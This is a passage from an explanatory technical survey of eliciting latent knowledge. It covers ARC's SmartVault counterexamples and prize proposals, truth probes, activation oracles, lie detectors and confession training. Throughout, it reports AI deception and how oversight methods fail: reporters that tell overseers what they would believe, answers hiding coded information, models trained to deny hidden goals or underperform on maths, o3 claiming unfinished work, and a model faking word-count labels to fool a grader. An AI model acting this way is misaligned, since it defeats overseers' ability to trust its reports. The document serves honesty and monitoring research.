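| 100 | 100 | 700 | Translator |
| 400 | 400 | 800 | Translator |
| 900 | 900 | 900 | Neither |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,100 | Simulator |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | Simulator |

A stronger penalty doesn't move the crossover, because *λ* multiplies both reporters' penalties, but the size of *λ* matters when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose objects have 400 cells, each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, and people mislabel one case in 1,000 in a way the simulator can copy. The translator's answers then add an average loss of 0.001, so it wins only if 400*λ* is more than 0.001. But if *λ* is above about 0.00125, both reporters lose to one that always answers "yes", which is wrong half the time but needs almost no computation.

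Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look up the answer in what the predictor has already computed. The translator still needs more time as the predictor grows, since it might have to check a great many variables in a predictor that has 10¹³ of them. But the simulator could also need more time if it has to solve hard problems that the predictor has already solved.

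The counterexample is that the training questions may contain no such problems. For example, if the footage shows an encrypted message, the simulator can't decipher it, but the predictor probably can't either, so translating doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones because they couldn't rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions on which translation would be faster.

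### Where the reporter looks

The predictor computes the predicted footage last, after it has computed the diamond's location, so a direct translator shouldn't need the footage. The next penalty therefore grows with all the computation that went into the activations the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

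Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can't give that answer until the screen rips, because only then would a person watching find out.

However, what people will believe can become clear before the truth does. A more careful robber rigs the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. Once the predictor has inferred that the camera is rigged, it can predict that people will think the diamond is safe, but it can't yet predict whether the robber will steal it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it has computed either the truth or what people will believe, so here it would answer "safe". The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

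Another penalty relies on a translator working only with the predictor it was made for. The translator might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would mean nothing in a different predictor. A simulator only needs to find the footage, so it should work with many predictors. Nobody can count all the predictors a reporter works with, so Christiano and colleagues proposed searching for a simpler predictor that also fits the reporter's answers and penalising the reporter if the search succeeds.

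A bad reporter can get around this penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. It then gets the best possible score because it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising a complicated predictor would take many parameters, so a complexity penalty could help. But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description. The Game of Life, for example, has three rules however many cells there are. Large objects can therefore make translation require many parameters, while memorising the predictor still requires few.

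### Consistency across inputs

A human simulator tries to give a convincing answer in each case separately, so its answers might look odd side by side. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably reporting what people can see. (Researchers also use consistency to train probes, but here it is a test of the reporter's answers.)

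In a subtler example from Christiano and colleagues, repeatedly accessing one place in the vault's memory looks harmless but is the first step of an attack on the camera. Among plans that do this, the predictor expects tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence of the diamond in 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the attack, and they give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each.

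When the diamond looks safe, the simulator therefore assigns equal probability to the two explanations. Over all these plans, it reports tampering in about 25% and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of plans. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% and a safe diamond in 1%, and the two coincide as often as chance predicts. Penalizing the simulator's unusual lack of overlap would therefore favour the translator.

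A bad reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious patterns disappear. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find these errors would be slow. But if the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, a model only twice the size of the human model might find most of them with a tiny fraction of the computation.

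This is the weakest of the counterexamples. The smaller model would miss tricks that only the full predictor can detect, so training could still favor translation if the checks covered enough of those tricks. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument far from conclusive, but they suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would establish the truth, but several incompatible stories can each be consistent.

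### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame all the counterexamples ARC had listed. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had also considered.

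One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator's answers change only when the footage does. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which stories a person would find plausible given the footage and uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one.

If a person would give a theft a 2% chance, this reporter announces a theft in 2% of such cases, whether or not one happened. It approves safe and unsafe plans at the same rate, so a planner learns nothing from its answers. These proposals earned only honourable mentions. Attempts to recognise a simulator by how easily someone could adapt it to predict human behaviour also earned only honourable mentions, because a simulator with scrambled workings would be hard to adapt to anything.

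The largest family of prize-winning proposals rewarded answers that helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. True stories should help much more than random ones. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, so entrants allowed only a few possible answers and required them to be consistent.

The reporter could still hide information in answers about things the footage doesn't reveal, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A developer can drop irrelevant questions like that one, but the footage may also not reveal whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

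Another winning proposal penalised abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a robber might take one second to put a fake screen in front of the camera, half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The translator gives much the same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works only if small changes in the predictor's state correspond to small changes in the world. This condition fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding the word "not" barely alters the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes.

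Other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually larger predictors and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. With the invented figures above, training would start well below 900 cells, where the translator has the smaller penalty, and add a few cells at a time. Each update to the translator would incur a small penalty, while switching to the simulator would incur one of at least 600 at once. But the predictor might at some point start reasoning in an entirely new way. The translator would then need a new set of definitions, and simulating a person for that part could incur a smaller penalty. The reporter might then be honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

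Proposals to compress the predictor's state also won prizes. The compressed version would contain enough to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the footage, and therefore too little to work out in detail what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center answered that the most efficient compression might rely on simulating a person, though it wasn't clear that anyone could compute it. The Center conceded that the approach seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder.

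Nearly all these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, and the counterexamples to the winning ideas usually require further pessimistic assumptions. The prize therefore narrowed the conditions under which a penalty would fail, but didn't produce a method that always works.

### How much a worst-case counterexample shows

One objection is that real training may never produce the predictors in these counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues report that many machine-learning researchers doubted that such theory had good feedback or much connection to actual risks. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes eliciting latent knowledge as making sense philosophically, but reports trouble turning it into experiments on current models. In the measurement-tampering experiments, some classifiers did rate fakes above real successes,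 but the experiments didn't test whether this happened because translation was too demanding.

Christiano and colleagues shared some of these concerns. They replied that they could test many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and that they used only counterexamples they believed they could make precise. They also argued that current models were too weak to show some of the failures, and that a solution might become urgent soon after the first clear experiments. Even without a solution, developers would know from the counterexamples what to watch for.

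This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that any particular failure is likely. A low loss and a low penalty don't prove that a reporter is honest. To find out whether a penalty helps a particular model, a developer would still have to test it on cases where the truth is known but an observer would be fooled.

Christiano and colleagues also said that if they had to use a powerful AI before anyone had solved the problem, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails is most likely to fail by saying what a person would believe, so an alarm that people wouldn't have raised themselves deserves attention. This reasoning no longer holds if the reporters are rewarded for disagreeing or for raising alarms.

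A planner that searches many plans can tolerate the extra false alarms. If ten reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of safe plans, together they reject about 40% of the safe plans. In the earlier search with ten safe plans among 1,000, about six safe plans would remain. But adding reporters doesn't help if they are all human simulators that miss the same tricks.

Christiano now thinks the worst case is worth preparing for, though he doesn't expect it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks some researchers should work on a backup in advance, because people may have only months or years to find one after a breakdown.

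### From penalties to explanations

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case was solvable, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. His co-authors' views differed. By the end of 2022, ARC had a new approach but no solution.

The approach grew out of the idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues in their original report, asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter always says that a diamond in the room at minute 10 is probably still there at minute 11. A direct translator might do this because the parts of the predictor that represent the diamond at those two times are strongly connected, whereas a human simulator does it because it searches for a consistent story. A training method that could tell these reasons apart could favour the translator, but Christiano and colleagues admitted they couldn't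 yet say exactly what a "reason" was.

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* traces mechanistic anomaly detection to a group of posts from late 2022. The method aims to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, then flag any new case where the same behaviour has a different cause. In trusted cases, the SmartVault's predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If it forecasts the same footage because it predicts that someone will rig the camera, the detector should flag the plan without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

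This requires what ARC calls heuristic explanations, which are formal descriptions of a network's structure that an algorithm can use to estimate how the network will behave. An explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on *k* random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of *Var/k*, where *Var* is the variance of the outputs. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an algorithm given a suitable explanation can do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has.

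The potential gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the chance of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC's clearest results so far are for untrained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports more accurate estimates than sampling for wide, simple networks with random parameters, without running the networks. He compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. The summary of his talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier tests on small language models, where methods that used the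 model's internals outperformed plain sampling but did worse than more sophisticated methods that didn't use them.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to the SmartVault, has made the least progress. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* described it as "mostly on the back burner" and an optional part of ARC's plan. Nobody had managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The post still lists distinguishing a good outcome from a hacked camera as one reason to want it.

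A finished network's workings could be impossible to extract from its parameters, as with the scrambled simulator from the prize. ARC hopes to avoid this by watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that an explanation has to cover any hidden scheming, even if the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting space on everything else that doesn't affect it. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC said the answers to most such questions had become much clearer, but might not be more comforting.

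*Returning to ARC* divides the programme into two bets. Christiano thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the programme fails, he sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

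Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the other direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team once aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but now prioritizes work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activations.

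## Reading answers from a model's internal activations

A developer can sometimes get useful information from a model's activations without understanding the whole network. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, which are called activations, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's list in the final layer. If activations differ consistently between statements the model represents as true and those it represents as false, a planner could use that difference as the report instead of the model's words.

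To look for such a difference, a developer collects statements that people know to be true or false, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. The developer then fits a probe that tells the two groups apart. A common kind uses logistic regression:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))*

*h* is the recorded list, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *w·h* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and *b* is a constant. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model doesn't change. If *w·h + b* is 2, *p* is 0.88, and if it is −2, *p* is 0.12.

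If a language model ran the SmartVault, the owner could add "The diamond will still be on the pedestal" to the description of a plan, run the text through the model, and take *p* as the report. The probe receives the activations but not the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares using a probe to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

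This probe needs labels, so, like any reporter trained on known answers, it may learn what a person would believe instead of the truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find the truth without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

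The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, because otherwise a probe could simply detect which word the text ends with. Finally, it fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p⁺* for "Yes" and *p⁻* for "No", and minimises the average over all questions of

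*(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when the probe assigns one of the answers a probability of 0.

| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
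| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both terms are necessary because a probe could get a perfect score on the first alone by outputting 0.5 for every input, or on the second alone by outputting 0 for every input.

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers. The probe's answer is the average of *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻*, which is 0.85 in the first row and 0.15 in the last. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels, though they also described a way to choose the orientation without labels in principle.

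On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still found the right answer in that model's activations about as often as before (83.8%, compared with 82.1%).

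A known objection is that many features other than truth satisfy both conditions, although Burns and colleagues expected few to. Any probe that gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other on every question has a loss of zero. For three questions there are eight ways to do this, and only one of them gets all three right. A person who thinks the diamond is safe also thinks it isn't gone, so a probe that tracks what a person would believe passes the test as easily as one that tracks the truth. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, cites later work questioning whether methods like CCS find knowledge or just the most salient feature. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, such methods picked up a character's opinion, which supports the objection.

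### The "quirky" models

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model whose output is wrong in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of twelve datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

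The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob's, where the two can differ. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.75, but a planner that accepted only scores above 0.5 would then reject all four statements. AUROC therefore doesn't show whether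 a particular threshold works.

Mallen and colleagues reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

*share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The floor came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling came from probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of contrasting answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. On the harder questions, the floor had an average AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

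CCS recovered 54% on the harder questions when it used Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when it used all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended. Some probes with random weights also separated true from false statements reasonably well once someone had chosen their orientation. A reasonably good score therefore doesn't show that a method has found anything special.

The researchers also tried to flag untruthful answers without working out the right ones. They combined the outputs of the probes at every layer, learned the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new case departed from it. This method, a simple version of the anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center wanted for the SmartVault, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. But the training had taught each model to switch cleanly between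 two ways of answering, and a model that learned to mislead some other way might not have such a clear separation.

### Questioning activations in words

A probe can answer only the question that its training labels posed. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free-form questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add the recorded activations to the placeholders:

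*h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|*

Here *h* is the placeholder's own activation, *v* is the activation under examination, and the bars mean length. The added term has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so the oracle can take activations from different sources without further adjustment.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, classified texts and guessed the words before or after a passage. Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a task with secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. These results are impressive because the oracles had not been trained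 on activations from a fine-tuned model, but an oracle that is wrong four times in five is unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often answer when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced the number of invented details by using better training conversations and activations from several layers. They also found an easy check: ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight samples agree. On the secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6% without the check to 94.3% among the answers it kept, but it kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases. In 1,000 cases, a planner would go from 466 right and 534 wrong answers to about 183 right and 11 wrong, with no answer in the other 806. The check is worth using if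 the planner can safely wait when it has no answer.

Agreement between repeated answers doesn't help if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for tampering could report ten times that it found none, even when tampering had occurred.

An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion, and it makes oracles hard to evaluate. In the SmartVault case, such an oracle would be no better than a human simulator.

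The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Some oracles answer "No" by default. On one task, this gave an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, even though the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" distinguished the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the options swapped, and averages the results, in case the oracle favours whichever option comes last.

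### Finding an answer that the model withholds

Dingeto adapted the concealed information test from police work, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's version gives a model a multiple-choice question and compares the activations for each option. The method uses questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes the average difference between the right option's activations and those of the wrong options. For a new question, it picks the option whose activations go furthest in the direction of that difference.

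When eight models were instructed to answer wrongly, the method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. On questions the models didn't know the answer to, its accuracy was only 28% to 40%. Accuracy also fell to about this level after training had removed the relevant knowledge. So the method can help a planner distinguish a reporter that is hiding an answer from one that doesn't have one, provided the right answer is among the options.

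*MechELK* is more elaborate, and its results are harder to interpret. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, describe three stages. The first breaks activations into many separate features and finds those that are more active with the correct answer than with the others. It also finds the layer where copying in activations from the correct answer most increases the model's probability of giving it. The second stage nudges each feature up and down by a small amount *ε* and computes

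*(P(correct | +ε) − P(correct | −ε)) / 2ε*

With *ε* at 0.1, a feature that moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.44 scores 0.2 and passes the threshold of 0.15. The third stage adds the passing features to the model's activations, and the model then answers.

Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for CCS, but the six results they list for each method average 83.4% and 74.0%. The more serious problem is that the procedure uses the correct answer to choose the features, the layer and the direction of the final push. A planner that already has the answer doesn't need the report, and if someone entered a wrong answer, the same steps might well push the model towards it. The method may help researchers study where a model stores a known fact, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it can reveal a fact its user doesn't already know.

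### Lies that the probe has not seen before

Liars' Bench is a collection of lies and honest replies from open-weight language models. It covers several kinds of lie, including some that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone, and existing detectors failed on some of them. Goyal, Cen and Ho used it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) to find out what an outside auditor needs to detect lies.

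They trained probes on a model's replies about whether a statement was true, after instructing the model either to be truthful or to deceive. They varied how much of the model the probe could read, how many transcripts it trained on (100 to 3,000), and how many parameters the probe had (1,200 to 30,000). The lowest level of access was the text of the reply. The next level added the probabilities the model gave to its words, and each later level added one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

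The first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, while a probe with no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. An auditor therefore gains a lot from seeing one layer, though the pattern varied between models, and deeper layers also helped for Mistral's model.

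Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three other kinds of lie: denying knowledge of an answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose, giving such a user a different answer from the model's usual one, and claiming the opposite of how the model has described itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. When the probes could read hidden layers, training them on more transcripts usually made them worse at detecting the new lies, and giving them more access also made them worse on some kinds. The probes had probably learned something about being told to lie, which helps less when a model lies for another reason. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to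 Generalize*, found a similar drop when they trained models to classify their own answers.

Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) created 13 models with a hidden belief or habit that they deny when asked. One assumes the user is female and uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentence into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes. Guessing would score 0.5. An established type of probe had a median of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.52 on the trained liars. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

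A larger and more varied training set seems to help a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. Most of these statements contradict something earlier in the same transcript, which makes them easy to label. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

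These probes were tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and only one denial was a lie. The transcripts looked alike, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. On five models, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. On two others it was just above 0.8, and on the last, which deliberately does badly at maths, it was 0.63.

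These results make the earlier failures look less fundamental, but the probe's median of 0.908 was no better than the 0.913 from simply comparing how strongly each model leaned towards admitting or denying the lie. As in the MASK benchmark, Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, so their probes aren't meant to catch misleading omissions.

### Truth, belief or something correlated with them

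Some philosophers doubt that a language model can have beliefs, because its training only teaches it to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they form true beliefs about many things. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular model has beliefs.

They propose four tests for whether a representation is belief-like, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true. It should be uniform, meaning it works the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it to decide what to output.

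Logistic regression selects for accuracy on the training statements, and CCS selects for one kind of coherence. Neither ensures uniformity or use. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is evidence that Goyal and colleagues' probes lack uniformity. Dingeto tested use by adding the "recognised" direction to the activations of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the model seems to use whatever the direction represents, but adding it usually wasn't enough to change the answer.

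A probe that reads a model's beliefs perfectly will still repeat the model's mistakes. A developer can check whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or the truth by testing it on questions that the model consistently gets wrong. If the probe gives the model's usual answer, it is reading belief or something close to it.

A model's belief may also depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones. When a user of the free version asked, it caught only 2% of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in its free-version role. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any probe's misses. They had better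 evidence for this kind of explanation with the model that does badly at maths, because the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Either way, a probe may find nothing if an auditor asks in the wrong context.

A probe's scores may also stop being trustworthy if developers train the model against it.

### Choosing a layer, training statements and a threshold

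Mallen and colleagues found that early layers contain little information about the answer, while probes on late layers are less predictable when the model's output becomes untruthful. They take the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, any layer that scores at least 0.88 qualifies. Bauer and colleagues' oracles worked best at 62% of the model's depth. Goyal and colleagues got nearly all their gain from the layer nearest the output, though on a familiar kind of lie. A user who expects unfamiliar cases should therefore start near the middle or combine several layers, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, and choose between these options by testing them on questions not used to fit the probe.

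The training statements should cover many subjects and many reasons for saying something false. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents with secret tasks, performance kept improving as they added examples from all 28 families, whereas Goyal and colleagues' probes often got worse on new lies when trained on more examples of a single kind. The statements should also include cases where the truth differs from whatever else a probe might pick up, such as true statements that the user disputes and false ones that most people believe. The developer can estimate how the probe will do on a new kind of lie by leaving one kind out of the training data and testing the probe on it.

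The right threshold depends on the decision, and AUROC doesn't determine it. Suppose the ship-or-hold planner uses a probe that scores how likely code is to be defective, and ships the code when the score is below a threshold. Suppose the scores of sound and defective code form two bell curves of equal width. The table shows what happens if the probe's AUROC falls from 0.98 in testing to 0.67 in use because defective code scores lower than it did in testing.

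| AUROC | Threshold | Sound code passed | Defective code passed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Best for 0.98 | 88% | 4% | 6.3 |
| 0.67 | Unchanged | 88% | 71% | −5.7 |
| 0.67 | Best for 0.67 | 16% | 5% | 0.3 |

With the old threshold, the planner loses more than half of what it would lose by shipping everything. With a new threshold, the probe barely helps but does no harm. The planner can choose the new threshold only if someone has checked enough real cases to notice the change.

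Published work has had problems with badly set thresholds too. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. They found a mistake in how its code set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. On models they had trained to lie, the established probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. It could still rank the replies to some extent, but its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place.

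A probe also raises many false alarms when lies are rare. If 1% of 10,000 reports are lies, a probe that catches 94% of them and flags 2% of honest reports will raise 292 alarms, 198 of them false. That may be acceptable if each alarm only leads someone to check a log. For the planner that searches 1,000 plans, the misses matter more. A probe that catches 94% of unsafe plans misses 6%, more than 50 times the planner's limit of 0.11%.

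## Training and prompting models to report on themselves

A planner can ask a model what it has just done and which instructions it broke, instead of reading the model's activations. But the model may have learned to give answers that a grader rewards. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to report on themselves, usually in a channel separate from the main answer.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

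The simplest version doesn't need a separate channel. o3, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained o3's successor on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the agent didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or removed the image that the user's question was about.

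The developer knows the truth in these cases because it built the obstacle. The model also fails often enough to learn how to report failure, which it needs to do if Smyth and colleagues' second explanation of overclaiming is right.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
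| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions with no proper answer, the share the model recognised as unanswerable rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

The method covers only obstacles that a developer thinks to build. In ordinary work, people may not know whether the model took a shortcut, in which case they have nothing to compare its admission with.

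### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message asks the model, after it has answered, for a second output called a confession. The confession lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and reports any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

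In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to convince the grader, although the sentences didn't follow those lengths. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as broken and mentioned the labels.

Keeping the rewards separate deals with Saunders's objection to rewarding an agent for explanations, because the agent no longer loses reward by admitting a flaw. Saunders's concern was that this loss could be greater than the reward for the explanation. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confession to a tip line on which the model can report itself, collect a reward and still keep what it gained by cheating.

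The judge doesn't know whether the model really broke an instruction, so a model that fooled the first grader might try to fool this one too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is nevertheless "the path of least resistance". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns more reward. But once it has done so, it can easily confess by showing how the trick works. If *v* is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and *h* the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more when

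*v > h*

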